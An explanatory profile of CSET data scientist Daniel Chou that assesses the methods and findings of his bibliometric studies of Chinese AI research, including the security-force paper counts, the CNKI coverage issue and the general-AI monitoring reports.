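# Daniel Chou, data scientist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

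## Chou's career, his role at CSET and the data he works with

Daniel H. Chou is a data scientist at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. Since at least 2020 he has measured how much research on artificial intelligence (AI) China publishes, which institutions do it, and how much of it involves the armed forces or the police. He mainly uses scholarly papers, though some of his studies draw on company records and military contract notices. He usually writes with colleagues and has said very little publicly on his own, so his personal opinions about China or AI are mostly unknown.

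### Education and career

Chou has a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the California Institute of Technology and a master's in computer science from Johns Hopkins University, according to CSET's staff page. Before CSET he worked at Defense Group, a contractor, where he analysed geospatial data, text and other unstructured material for government clients. He also played the board game Go for the United States at the first World Mind Sports Games.

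There is no public record of the date Chou joined CSET. The earliest trace of him there is an acknowledgement in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, which the CSET researchers Dunham, Melot and Murdick posted in February 2020. They thanked Chou and several other people for "feedback and ideas" but did not give his affiliation, so he may or may not have been on the staff by then. The oldest report on his staff page, about China's programme to merge AI with neuroscience, dates from September 2020. Six months later he was the second author, after Murdick, of a brief on Chinese military and police research, *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (2021). His job title was still data scientist on CSET's *Our Team* page in July 2026 and on his own page in August 2026, and there is no public sign of a change since.

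### CSET and his co-authors

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, according to *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a CSET report on the Chinese military's use of AI. It studies AI, advanced computing and biotechnology for policymakers, and CSET (2023) described its product as "data-driven analysis." Helen Toner was its executive director in July 2026. The staff includes specialists on particular countries and technologies as well as data scientists and software engineers, and most of Chou's reports combine the two kinds of expertise.

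Chou's most frequent co-authors are William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. Hannas is CSET's lead analyst and studies how China acquires foreign technology and know-how. Chang is a senior specialist on Chinese science and technology. She trained in mathematical statistics in Taipei and began as a data analyst at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. She later spent 12 years teaching US government agencies to analyse Chinese-language documents, and joined CSET in 2019, according to CSET's *Huey-Meei Chang* page. Chou, Hannas and Chang wrote a series of reports on China's pursuit of general AI, meaning AI that works across many tasks and in new situations. Brian Fleeger co-wrote one of them, from July 2022, according to CSET's listing. Hannas and Chang also publish as a pair, most recently CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* in November 2026.

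Dewey Murdick, the lead author of the 2021 brief on the security forces, joined CSET from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, as founding director of data science. By January 2022, CSET's team page listed him as director of the centre. Chou worked on a study of Chinese military contracts with Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, a research fellow. McFaul spoke to the press about the study for CSET. By July 2026, neither McFaul nor Murdick was on the team list.

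Chou is the sole author of two works, both from 2022. One is *Counting AI Research*, about national totals of AI papers. The other supplements the 2021 brief by extending its count to more military bodies and to universities with military ties. The idea for the supplement came partly from Hannas and Chang, whom Chou thanks in the acknowledgements for "planting the seed for this series of analyses". He also thanks Murdick for comments on an earlier version of part of it, and takes sole responsibility for the remaining errors. These two works are the best place to start for a reader who wants to know how Chou himself reasons about evidence, since he shares the conclusions of the joint reports with his co-authors.

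### Comments in the press

Journalists have covered the joint studies fairly often, but they have mostly talked to Chou's colleagues. McFaul and Bresnick discussed the contract study with the *Wall Street Journal*, and *The Diplomat* interviewed Hannas and Chang about Chinese AI. Only one of the press items on Chou's staff page credits a contribution to him individually. It is a *Newsweek* article of 18 January 2025, *How U.S. Forces and NASA could Inadvertently be Spying for China*, which raised the possibility that action cameras made by Insta360 collect data useful for espionage. Insta360 is a Shenzhen company whose customers include NASA and the US Air Force. According to CSET's notice of the article, Chou "offered his expertise", but the notice does not repeat any of his remarks or show what he thinks about the cameras.

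An older version of Wikipedia's article *Insta360* names the reporter as Deirdre Kirsten Tatlow and attributes the technical work to security specialists at Parallax Research and a second, unnamed firm. According to that version, they found that the cameras communicated with 276 foreign endpoints, including servers in China and Russia, and sent audio to iFlyTek, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Wikipedia's editors have since removed the passage, so its details warrant some caution. The passage does not connect Chou with the tests.

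### The merged corpus

Chou's counts of papers start from CSET's merged corpus, a collection of scholarly publications that CSET assembles from six sources and clears of duplicates. Five of the sources are mostly in English: Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph, Papers With Code, and arXiv, an open repository where scientists post papers before or alongside journal publication. The sixth is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language academic papers. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), which republishes some of CSET's figures, puts the corpus at over 270 million scholarly works.

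Chou explains in CSET's *Counting AI Research* that CSET added CNKI because both the language of a paper and its place of publication affect the totals. An analyst who counts only papers in the mostly English sources will miss much of what Chinese researchers publish at home, probably most of all from institutions with little reason to seek foreign readers. Adding CNKI creates a problem for world rankings, though not for studies of China alone, because China gets a fuller count than some other countries do. None of the six sources is a dedicated database of Japanese or Korean papers, for example.

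### Two ways of finding AI papers

Nobody has an agreed definition of an AI paper, so CSET needs a working one, and it has two.

Keyword search is the simpler method. People draw up a list of terms, and a paper counts as AI if at least one appears in its title, abstract or full text. Chou used a list in English and Chinese for the security-force studies and said he did so for consistency, since the same procedure works in both languages. The search is broad, so a paper that only applies a known AI technique to, for example, medical scans counts the same as a paper that invents one.

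The alternative is an AI classifier, a model that predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper is about AI. The 2020 paper by Dunham and colleagues describes how CSET built it. Scientists who post papers to arXiv choose subject labels for them, and editors then review the labels. Dunham and colleagues treated six of these labels as AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics and multiagent systems. About 107,000 papers from 2010 to 2019 had at least one of the six. The team used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to convert each title and abstract into numbers, then trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether a paper had one of the labels. They could then run it on papers that had never been on arXiv. In effect, an AI paper is defined as one that would probably get an AI label if it were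 posted to arXiv.

A more direct approach had already worked poorly for others. The publisher Elsevier had cut 800,000 candidate keywords to 797, but its outside experts still could not agree on a common set that was both broad enough and specific enough.

Dunham and colleagues tested the methods on arXiv papers whose labels they knew. They reported precision (P, the share of selected papers that are about AI), recall (R, the share of all AI papers that were selected) and the F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

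| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's list of 100 keywords | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Elsevier's keywords plus a trained model | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| CSET's classifier | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The two methods differ mostly in recall. Out of every 100 AI papers, the keyword search would have found 43 and the classifier 85. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the test used arXiv labels, which the classifier had also learned from. Papers outside arXiv had no such labels, so the team relied on indirect signs, such as how many papers the classifier selected from well-known AI journals.

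In the same paper, CSET's keyword list did best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote it, with an F1 score of 0.61, and steadily worse on older ones. If the decline comes from missed papers, a count based on such a list will understate the early years and overstate growth. It is hard to say how far this affects Chou's studies. He searched full texts where he had them, which should help with older papers. So should his bilingual list, which he notes in the CSET supplement covers what researchers regarded as AI before deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most current systems.

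The classifier works only on English. For its Country Activity Tracker, a public tool for comparing countries, CSET therefore combined it with a keyword search in English and Chinese. In a later round of tests, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommended the classifier for papers in English but did not evaluate Chinese keyword search on Chinese papers, so the error rate is missing for the language most important to Chou's subject.

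### Research clusters

CSET also groups papers into research clusters, whose papers cite one another more than they cite papers outside the cluster. A cluster usually corresponds to a topic. An analyst can find AI research by counting every paper in clusters where the share of AI papers passes some threshold. This method can pick up relevant work that uses unfamiliar vocabulary, but it also includes neighbouring papers that are not about AI and misses AI papers in clusters mostly about something else.

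### Who gets the credit

CSET assigns AI papers to organisations and countries using the affiliations that authors list. A paper counts once for each organisation or country represented among its authors, however many of them work there. According to CSET's guidance on measuring research output, each country gets full credit because nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. National totals therefore add up to more than the number of papers. In 2021, collaborations between the United States and China made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese ones.

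To find organisations, Chou searched the affiliations for English and Chinese variants of their names, including historical names and abbreviations. Where a foreign institution had a similar name, as with National Defence University, he also required the word "China" or "PLA" (People's Liberation Army).

### A made-up example

Suppose the six sources hold five records, two of which are the same paper. After CSET removes the duplicate, four papers remain:

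- Paper A, in English, is about neural networks for drones. Two authors work at University X in China and one at University Y in the United States.
- Paper B, in Chinese and found only in CNKI, has an AI term in its title. Its authors work at University X and at Institute Z, also in China.
- Paper C, in English, describes a robot that improves its grip by trial and error, but contains none of the listed terms. Its authors all work at University Y.
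- Paper D, in English, is about calibrating camera lenses and has nothing to do with AI. Its authors all work at Institute Z.

Suppose also that the classifier labels the English papers correctly, and that A, C and D form a research cluster, which passes the threshold because two of its three papers are about AI. Paper B belongs to another cluster that does not pass.

| Method | Papers counted as AI | China | United States |
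|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A, B | 2 | 1 |
| Classifier, English papers only | A, C | 1 | 2 |
| Classifier plus keyword search | A, B, C | 2 | 2 |
| Research clusters | A, C, D | 2 | 2 |

China can lead, trail or tie on the same four papers, depending on the method. When the classifier and keyword search are used together, University X gets two papers, University Y gets two and Institute Z gets one. Paper A counts only once for University X, even though it has two authors from that university.

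The credit rule can also change the result. Some analysts divide each paper among its authors. China would then get two-thirds of paper A and the United States one-third, and the third row would change from a tie to a Chinese lead of 1.67 to 1.33.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, divides credit in this way. It found that from 2018 to 2022 China produced more highly cited machine-learning research than the United States, and that the two were about level in natural language processing. When CSET ran a similar analysis on its own corpus, the United States came out ahead in both fields. Besides dividing credit differently, ASPI used a different collection of papers, identified fields by keyword search rather than by CSET's predicted fields of study, and had another way of deciding which papers were highly cited. It is unclear from the comparison which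 of these four differences reversed the ranking.

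## Counting papers: Chinese security forces and national AI output

China's army and police publish most of their open AI research in Chinese, so a search of only English-language sources will miss nearly all of it. Chou, Dewey Murdick, Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein showed this in their 2021 brief on the security forces. They counted papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author at the People's Liberation Army, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) or the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that deals with unrest, terrorism and disasters.

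| Papers, 2010–2019 | In CNKI | Elsewhere | CNKI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 597,753 | 118,131 | 83% |
| AI | 51,602 | 3,734 | 93% |

AI made up about 9 percent of the forces' papers in CNKI but only 3 percent of their papers elsewhere. An English-language search would therefore understate both the amount of AI research they do and its share of their work.

The number of AI papers also grew quickly, by an average of 18 percent (1,116 papers) a year from 2017 to 2019, while the forces' output on all topics fell by about 3 percent a year. The growth in AI is probably real, but the overall fall is less certain. Murdick and colleagues mention in a footnote that the world total in their databases also fell, by just under 2 percent a year. World science almost certainly did not shrink in those years. More likely, the databases were still missing some recent papers when the team searched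 them in October 2020. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data platform, now warns in its *Documentation* for the merged corpus that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. If papers were missing from the team's search, the forces' total output may have fallen less than it seemed, or not at all, and their AI output may have grown even faster.

### From 49,105 papers to 13,093

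To find out what the forces were working on, the team used CSET's research clusters. They could place 49,105 of the CNKI papers, which fell into 14,238 clusters. More than half (27,786) were in computer science clusters, but 7,192 were in engineering and 3,268 in medicine. Researchers at hospitals or other medical bodies had co-authored 12 percent of the AI papers, so a paper counted here as military AI can easily be about a medical task such as reading X-rays.

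The team then kept only the clusters that were substantially about AI, meaning those in which at least 25 percent of the papers either matched the Chinese keywords or counted as AI according to CSET's classifier. This left 13,093 of the security forces' papers, or 27 percent. The other 36,000 or so also matched the keywords but were in clusters mostly about other subjects. The threshold is a matter of judgement and fairly loose, since CSET required a majority when it compared methods in 2023.

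Finally, the team sorted the remaining clusters into computer vision, natural language processing and robotics. A cluster went into one of these fields if at least 25 percent of its papers belonged there and no other field had more. All other clusters went into a general group.

| Force | General | Computer vision | Language processing | Robotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 285 | 470 | 47 | 9 | 811 |
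| People's Armed Police | 151 | 189 | 6 | 11 | 357 |
| PLA Air Force | 1,217 | 650 | 14 | 45 | 1,926 |
| PLA Ground Force and other PLA bodies | 3,190 | 2,963 | 283 | 304 | 6,740 |
| PLA Navy | 1,122 | 628 | 26 | 123 | 1,899 |
| PLA Rocket Force | 696 | 603 | 7 | 54 | 1,360 |
| All | 6,661 | 5,503 | 383 | 546 | 13,093 |

The rows add up exactly to the total, so a paper by two forces probably counts twice, though such papers are too few to affect the overall result.

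Computer vision is by far the largest of the three named fields, which Murdick and colleagues made one of their main findings. It accounts for more than half of the papers from the two police forces and about 41 percent of the PLA's. The general group is even larger, with just over half of all the papers, so the three-way split gives little information about half of the portfolio. This group includes some of the work of most obvious military interest, such as targeting, multi-target tracking, path planning and intrusion detection.

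The low figure for language processing also calls for caution because the table covers only CNKI. When the team added the forces' papers from other sources, the number of language-processing clusters with at least one of their papers nearly doubled, from 97 to 186. In computer vision, it rose by about a third, from 533 to 702. Overall, though, the English papers covered mostly the same topics as the Chinese ones. Of the 1,690 AI clusters with security-force papers from CNKI, all but one also contained English papers by the forces. Someone who read only the English papers would have found most of the topics but badly misjudged how much work the forces had done on them.

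### From topics to weapons

Murdick and colleagues also looked at a few clusters for each force and compared them with other public evidence. The Air Force had 106 papers in a cluster that dealt largely with target recognition, including how to combine conflicting evidence about a target. It wrote 56 of them with members of the Seven Sons, a group of seven universities under the industry ministry that do much defence research. Northwestern Polytechnical University co-wrote nearly all of those 56.

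How much such a cluster proves depends on the other evidence. The link between research and technology is fairly direct for the police ministry. One of its research centres sponsored two papers in a cluster on tracking objects in video, and in 2017 the same centre unveiled a surveillance system for airports in Nanjing and Chengdu. The evidence is weaker for the Rocket Force, whose researchers wrote 25 of the security forces' 123 papers in a cluster on autonomous missile navigation. Murdick and colleagues write that this research "has already paid dividends", citing the CH-901, a munition that can circle an area before it attacks, which a state aerospace company unveiled in 2018. They offer no evidence that the company used the Rocket Force's research, and the research and the munition may simply reflect the same military interest.

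### Chou's 2022 supplement

In the CSET supplement, Chou extended the count to 2020 and broke it down by institution. As before, the security forces published mostly in Chinese, and their AI output rose, especially after 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. Chou notes the timing but does not claim that the plan caused the increase.

AI made up 32 percent of the police ministry's publications in 2020, compared with 19 percent at 37 universities run by the PLA or the Central Military Commission and 16 percent at the Seven Sons. The Seven Sons published more AI papers than any other group in the supplement, but their share was lower because they also published a great deal on other subjects. Chou included local public security bureaus and police universities in the police ministry's count, so the 32 percent describes Chinese police research broadly, not just the ministry's headquarters.

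Chou found few AI papers from either of two PLA bodies that other analysts had described as key drivers of military AI: the Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and the Equipment Development Department. He found none from either body outside CNKI. By comparison, Tsinghua University produced more than 1,600 AI papers in CNKI in 2020. Chou suggests that staff may publish under other affiliations or that the research may be classified. The Equipment Development Department may also mostly pay others to do research, which would not show up in a count of authors.

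Unlike the security forces, the Seven Sons published more AI papers outside CNKI than in it from 2018 onwards. The counts that year were 3,802 outside and 3,781 in it, a gap of 21 papers out of nearly 7,600, which is far too small to trust given the errors of a keyword search. The long-term move towards English-language venues is more believable than the exact year of the crossover.

### National totals with and without CNKI

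In *Counting AI Research*, published by CSET in July 2022, Chou applied the same concern about language to whole countries. He counted AI papers in the merged corpus with and without CNKI, so any difference between the totals must come from CNKI.

According to CSET's summary of the brief, China already led in research output, by more than many English-language sources suggested. Chou was correcting earlier counts like the one in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2020), which used 60 years of abstracts from Scopus, a large international database, and found that China's growth slowed once it had caught up with the United States. Those data could not show how much additional work Chinese researchers were publishing at home.

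Adding a database of Chinese journals can hardly lower China's total, so the useful part of Chou's result is the size of the change. The correction seems fair for comparing China with the United States, whose researchers publish overwhelmingly in English.

Chou said explicitly that he was measuring quantity. He treated the number of papers as a sign of interest in a field and left citations, the usual proxy for quality, to other studies.

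### Errors in the keyword search

Chou's security-force counts depend on keyword search, which again did worse than the classifier when Christian Schoeberl, Autumn Toney and James Dunham retested both for CSET in 2023. They searched titles and abstracts with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. On arXiv papers with known labels, 79 percent of the papers the search selected were about AI, and it found 62 percent of all the AI papers. The classifier's figures were 89 and 87 percent. An ideal method would select nearly all papers from 13 leading AI conferences, but the keyword search selected 50 percent and the classifier 81 percent. The classifier had some advantage because its training data included many of the conference papers.

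The English list includes "image processing", "feature extraction" and "information retrieval", which have long been common terms in ordinary engineering. Terms like these may partly explain why no other method found 28 percent of the papers that the keywords found in the merged corpus. They may also have raised the police ministry's 32 percent, because a good deal of forensic work on fingerprints and faces would match them even if it used nothing most people would now call AI.

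The search method also affected each country's measured share. From 2010 onwards, China's share of AI papers in the merged corpus was 44 percent by keyword search, 38 percent by the classifier and 35 percent by research clusters, while the American share stayed at 13 or 14 percent. The classifier cannot process papers that are only in Chinese, but these probably do not explain the whole six-point gap between the classifier and the keyword search, since 96 percent of the papers from the keyword search had an English title or abstract. Keyword search seems to raise China's share for another reason too, perhaps because Chinese researchers publish more applied engineering.

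Chou used keywords to be consistent across languages, which is a sensible aim for a study that compares Chinese with English publications, but the same procedure may not produce the same error rate in both. CSET developed the two lists separately, and the English one is three times as long. Without a test of the Chinese list on Chinese papers, nobody can say which language the method favours. For work in both languages, Schoeberl and his co-authors chose accuracy over consistency, using the classifier for English text and keywords only for Chinese.

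A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the 2021 brief. If the English keywords found only half of the forces' English AI papers, as they did with the conference papers, and the Chinese keywords found all of the Chinese ones, the true English total would be about 7,500 instead of 3,734, and CNKI's share would drop from 93 to 87 percent. The share would fall to 83 percent, the figure for all topics, only if the English search missed about two-thirds of the English papers. Chou also searched full texts, which should have reduced the misses. The finding that the forces publish AI research overwhelmingly in Chinese is therefore quite safe. They probably also publish a larger share of their AI research in Chinese than of their other research, but this is less certain.

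Switching to the classifier would have made little difference to most of the brief, because it would have replaced the keywords only for the 7 percent of AI papers outside CNKI. Better evidence for the rest would require people to read a sample of the Chinese papers and check how many were really about AI.

### Quality, secrecy and affiliation

Even a perfect search would leave large gaps. Murdick and colleagues did not judge the quality of the papers, so a cadet's routine exercise counts the same as an important new method. They warned that a paper does not necessarily reflect the official position of its authors' institution. They did not check whether authors held second appointments elsewhere, and they counted research funded by the forces only if at least one author came from the forces.

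Secrecy is the hardest problem, because its extent is unknown. The team left out the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, after finding only 21 papers from it in CNKI between 2005 and mid-2020. That low count is unlikely to mean the ministry has no interest in AI. Because the People's Armed Police publishes less than the police ministry, Murdick and colleagues suggest that it keeps more of its research secret. But it may just do less research, and a count of public papers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

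Published papers are generally good evidence that an institution's researchers are working on a topic, but a lack of papers is weak evidence that the institution is not. Paper counts provide almost no evidence of whether a technology works or whether any unit uses it. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* similarly advises against treating a country's research output as a measure of its technological leadership, particularly in fields where companies and armed forces do much of the work and publish little of it.

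### China's share in recent data

China still publishes the most AI papers, and its lead over the United States appears to have grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put China at 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024, Europe at 11.1, India at 7.6 and the United States at 7.3. These shares look low because 39.3 percent of the papers had no known country. Excluding those papers, China has about 29 percent and the United States 12. The report covers only publications in English.

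Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, divided the credit for joint papers among their authors. By this count, China's share of AI publications rose from 23.7 percent in 2021 to 33.1 percent in 2024. His provisional figures for 2025 were 35.9 percent for China and 12.0 percent for the United States.

Both studies use OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works with uneven coverage of some non-English-speaking countries, so they are not fully independent. In Hung's series, China's share falls from 28.7 percent in 2010 to 17.0 percent in 2015, then recovers. A real drop that large seems unlikely, so some of the later rise may also come from changes in the catalogue. China's exact share is therefore much less certain than its first-place ranking.

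Studies disagree more about the most influential papers. According to CSET's guidance on research output, China passed the United States in 2016 in AI papers above the 90th percentile for citations. But *The state of global AI research*, a report by CSET's ETO covering 2017 to 2022, found that the United States had authors on 36 percent of the top tenth of AI papers and China on 31 percent. One plausible reason for the difference is that ETO's newer data contain far fewer Chinese journals, and so fewer citations from them. More recent counts favour China. Stanford HAI credited it with 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, and Hung credited it with nearly half of all high-impact AI publications in 2025.

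### CSET's loss of CNKI

CSET's current public figures no longer include AI papers that exist only in Chinese. The merged corpus has changed since Chou used it and now has five sources (The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Papers with Code), which do not include CNKI. ETO says earlier versions covered Chinese journals better, but it and many other organisations outside China can no longer get access. In its *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, a public tool for tracking research trends, ETO attributes this to Chinese policies and warns users not to draw firm conclusions about China's total output. It gives a similar warning about missing Chinese-language papers in its *Documentation* for the Country Activity Tracker.

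Other publishers of the data have taken a while to reflect the change. In November 2025, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) still described the CSET series as covering publications in English and Chinese. By April 2026, Our World in Data had changed the description to say that the series includes only articles with an English title or abstract and has limited coverage of Chinese research.

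The loss of CNKI probably matters more than the requirement for English text. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract, which the classifier can read, but only if the paper is in the corpus to begin with. CSET's own figures suggest how large the effect is:

| Count | CNKI in the corpus | Years | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, keyword search | Yes | 2010 onwards | 44% | 13% | 3.4 |
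| CSET, classifier | Yes | 2010 onwards | 38% | 14% | 2.7 |
| ETO, Research Almanac, December 2024 | No | 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 1.5 |

The Almanac's ratio is by far the lowest, even though it covers later years, when China's share should if anything have been higher. The other sources in the corpus also changed, so CNKI may not account for all of the difference. But the gap is in the direction Chou reported in 2022, and because of it, a reader comparing CSET's older and newer figures could mistake a change of sources for a Chinese decline.

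ETO credits Chou with preparing the Chinese-language data for the merged corpus. Without CNKI, CSET cannot repeat his comparison of national totals for recent years. An update of the security-force brief would be affected even more, because 93 percent of the AI papers in the original were available only in CNKI.

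## Papers and documents read by experts: China's work on general AI

Counting AI papers cannot separate routine applications from attempts to build much more capable AI. For their reports on general AI, Chou, Hannas and Chang therefore used databases mainly to find material, which specialists then read and judged. They and various co-authors argue that China is seriously trying to build general AI, using several approaches.

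### Thirty institutions and a "watchboard"

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues described the work of some 30 Chinese organisations that they considered relevant to general AI. They divided the work into three routes: mainstream machine learning, in which programs learn from large amounts of data; brain-inspired AI, which copies features of biological brains; and brain-computer interfaces, which link a person's brain to a machine and might one day combine the abilities of both.

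Some of these organisations are much more clearly linked to general AI than others. Alibaba's DAMO Academy had declared that it wanted its trillion-parameter model to lead the world in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual English term for AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A hospital centre in Shanghai was listed for its brain-computer interfaces, though its stated goal was to treat depression and other psychiatric illnesses. Hannas, Chang and colleagues later set aside most papers on such interfaces for a separate study. By then they had found 4,078 by Chinese authors, only a few of which dealt specifically with AGI, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023). Judging by published papers, brain-computer interfaces are the least convincing of the three routes.

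The 2022 report also proposed a "watchboard", a system that would alert analysts to Chinese progress towards general AI. It was meant to give early warning of dangerous or strategically important advances, and to prevent exaggerated fears such as the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Better information might also show where the United States and China could work together on safety.

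The design centred on a relational database, which stores facts in linked tables. It covered organisations and people, so an analyst could map who worked where, who wrote together and who cited whom. The team began to fill it with the institutions on their list, Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes and authors from Chinese journals. They then compiled a list of keywords in Chinese and English and two lists of warning signs, which ranged from new computing capacity to the "disappearance" of significant researchers. Software would regularly search the database, the merged corpus, news feeds and the wider internet for the keywords, and people would check the matches.

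The keyword list was a first attempt and has some obvious errors. It expands RSI, which in writing about AI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, as "relative strength index", a stock-market indicator. It also translates "architecture search", the automatic design of neural networks, with the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. Searches for these terms would mostly return irrelevant material.

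Hannas and colleagues described two early test cases, which they called a success and a failure. The success was Xiamen University, where an "artificial brain" project had ended about ten years earlier. In 2021 their searches found a new AI institute there, researchers who spoke of AGI, and many papers written with companies that had AGI programmes, including 93 with Tencent. They counted this as a success even though they admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme and that the joint papers showed only that the institutions collaborated.

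The researchers did not anticipate the May 2021 announcement by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone of plans for a general AI platform in Wuhan. In retrospect, they found earlier signs, including a $10.2 million brain-mapping grant to a Wuhan scientist, which they had dismissed as an outlier because comparable grants averaged less than $120,000. This case is a better argument for the watchboard, since even a simple system could flag a grant of that size, though it would presumably also flag many insignificant ones.

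There is no public sign that the watchboard became a permanent service. Its designers proposed a team of 11 and offered to transfer their methods to any non-commercial American or allied organisation willing to take on the work. OODA Loop, a technology and security news service, praised the pilot in October 2022 but warned that promising university projects often never leave academia. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, said that they monitored threats from Chinese AI at CSET, so the work continued in some form. But Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, wrote that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI, which suggests that their own system was not running at the scale they wanted.

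Their most consistent recommendation is monitoring. In the 2023 report they called for a national programme run jointly by the government, universities and policy institutes, because a small team could not keep doing the work by hand. They also encouraged contact with Chinese researchers on AI safety and warned that restricting access to scientific journals could feed false assumptions on both sides. CSET later lost access to CNKI, the kind of restriction they had warned about.

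### Choosing 850 papers

The 2022 list relied heavily on institutions' descriptions of themselves. In CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, Hannas, Chang, Chou and Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown, checked whether Chinese scientists were also publishing relevant research. They began with a dozen topics where AI was weak or might benefit from ideas about the brain, such as memory, reasoning and learning from very few examples. They turned these into Chinese and English search terms and searched the merged corpus, CNKI, other journal collections and the internet.

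The search returned about 500 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. The team removed pure neuroscience and studies that merely used AI to analyse brain data, then used a points system to pick out the most interesting third of the rest. A paper got two points if an expert considered it significant, and one each for a highly ranked journal, a national funder, many citations and many downloads. It needed three points, so it could qualify without the expert's approval by meeting three of the other criteria. The team kept the lower-scoring papers too, but looked up other work only by the selected papers' authors, which added about 130 papers for a total of 506.

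The team ran further searches starting from leading scientists in earlier CSET research, related papers suggested by CNKI, funding codes, the websites of AI institutes, and English-language journals and conferences. The English papers were the hardest to handle because many different Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet. The team could not match 30 percent of these papers' first authors to names in Chinese characters. After several more rounds of removing irrelevant papers, they had 850, having left out thousands on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and similar applications.

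The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors and covered all twelve topics. Sixty-one papers discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. Hannas and colleagues concluded that China's claim to be working towards general AI was genuine.

They saw this as consistent with their 2020 study of AI and neuroscience, written with Catherine Aiken. That study used a smaller, machine-generated sample of 352 papers on ten topics related to brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues reported in 2022 that 74 percent of the Chinese AI researchers who responded to a 2020 survey expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI.

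### Leading institutions

The team also searched the new collection for 20 organisations that the 2022 report had highlighted for their public interest in AGI. It found 17, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. Two of the missing three were brain research centres whose papers the team had excluded because AI played only a supporting role.

The result suggests that organisations that talk about general AI also publish relevant research. But the check was not independent, because some searches had started from scientists in CSET's earlier work and from the websites of AI institutes. The average of 3.9 is also easy to exceed, because many of the 370 institutions it covers contributed very little.

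CSET's report also says that five Beijing institutions "account for 587, or 70 percent" of the collection. This is probably too high. The report gives these counts:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | 39 |
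| Sum | 587 |

The five counts add up to exactly 587, so a paper from two of these institutions seems to count twice. Such papers must be fairly common, because the 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which makes about 1,440 credits for 850 papers. The Beijing institutions also share staff. Xu Bo, for example, heads both the Institute of Automation and the AI school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If every paper from that university also came from the Institute of Automation, and every paper from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also came from Peking or Tsinghua, the five would account for at most 444 papers, or 52 percent of the 850.

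Beijing would still be well ahead, since the leading institution elsewhere, Zhejiang University, had only 61 papers. However, the search may have favoured Beijing. Two of the three English-language journals the team searched by name were successive versions of a journal published by the Institute of Automation, which came second in the ranking. Beijing's big institutions also publish a lot of AI research of every kind, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether general AI research is more concentrated there than other AI research.

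Foreign institutions had a much smaller part. Sixty-six papers had an author with an American affiliation, and 18 had one with a British affiliation. The University of California, Los Angeles, stood out with 28 claimed affiliations, which the paper attributes to Zhu Songchun, who worked there for 18 years before he became director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It concludes that foreign contributions support the research but do not drive it. That seems right, though the count covered only three or four authors per paper and so may have missed some foreign ones.

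### Limits of a hand-picked collection

Papers chosen to test a claim can show that a kind of research exists, but not how high it ranks among a country's priorities or how the country compares with others. Hannas and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the collection is not meant to represent Chinese AI research as a whole, that they did not aim to compare China with other countries, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind it. They also think they may have missed a lot, because they could not read the full texts of Chinese theses and because countries keep some strategic research secret.

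These caveats are a good answer if the conclusion is only that Chinese scientists do research relevant to general AI. Even that was easy to show, because the twelve topics included computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and learning from few examples, which machine-learning researchers study almost everywhere. The team also accepted work as brain-inspired "in a de facto sense" if it aimed at some human mental ability, whether or not it had anything to do with the brain. The same search would almost certainly find many American papers.

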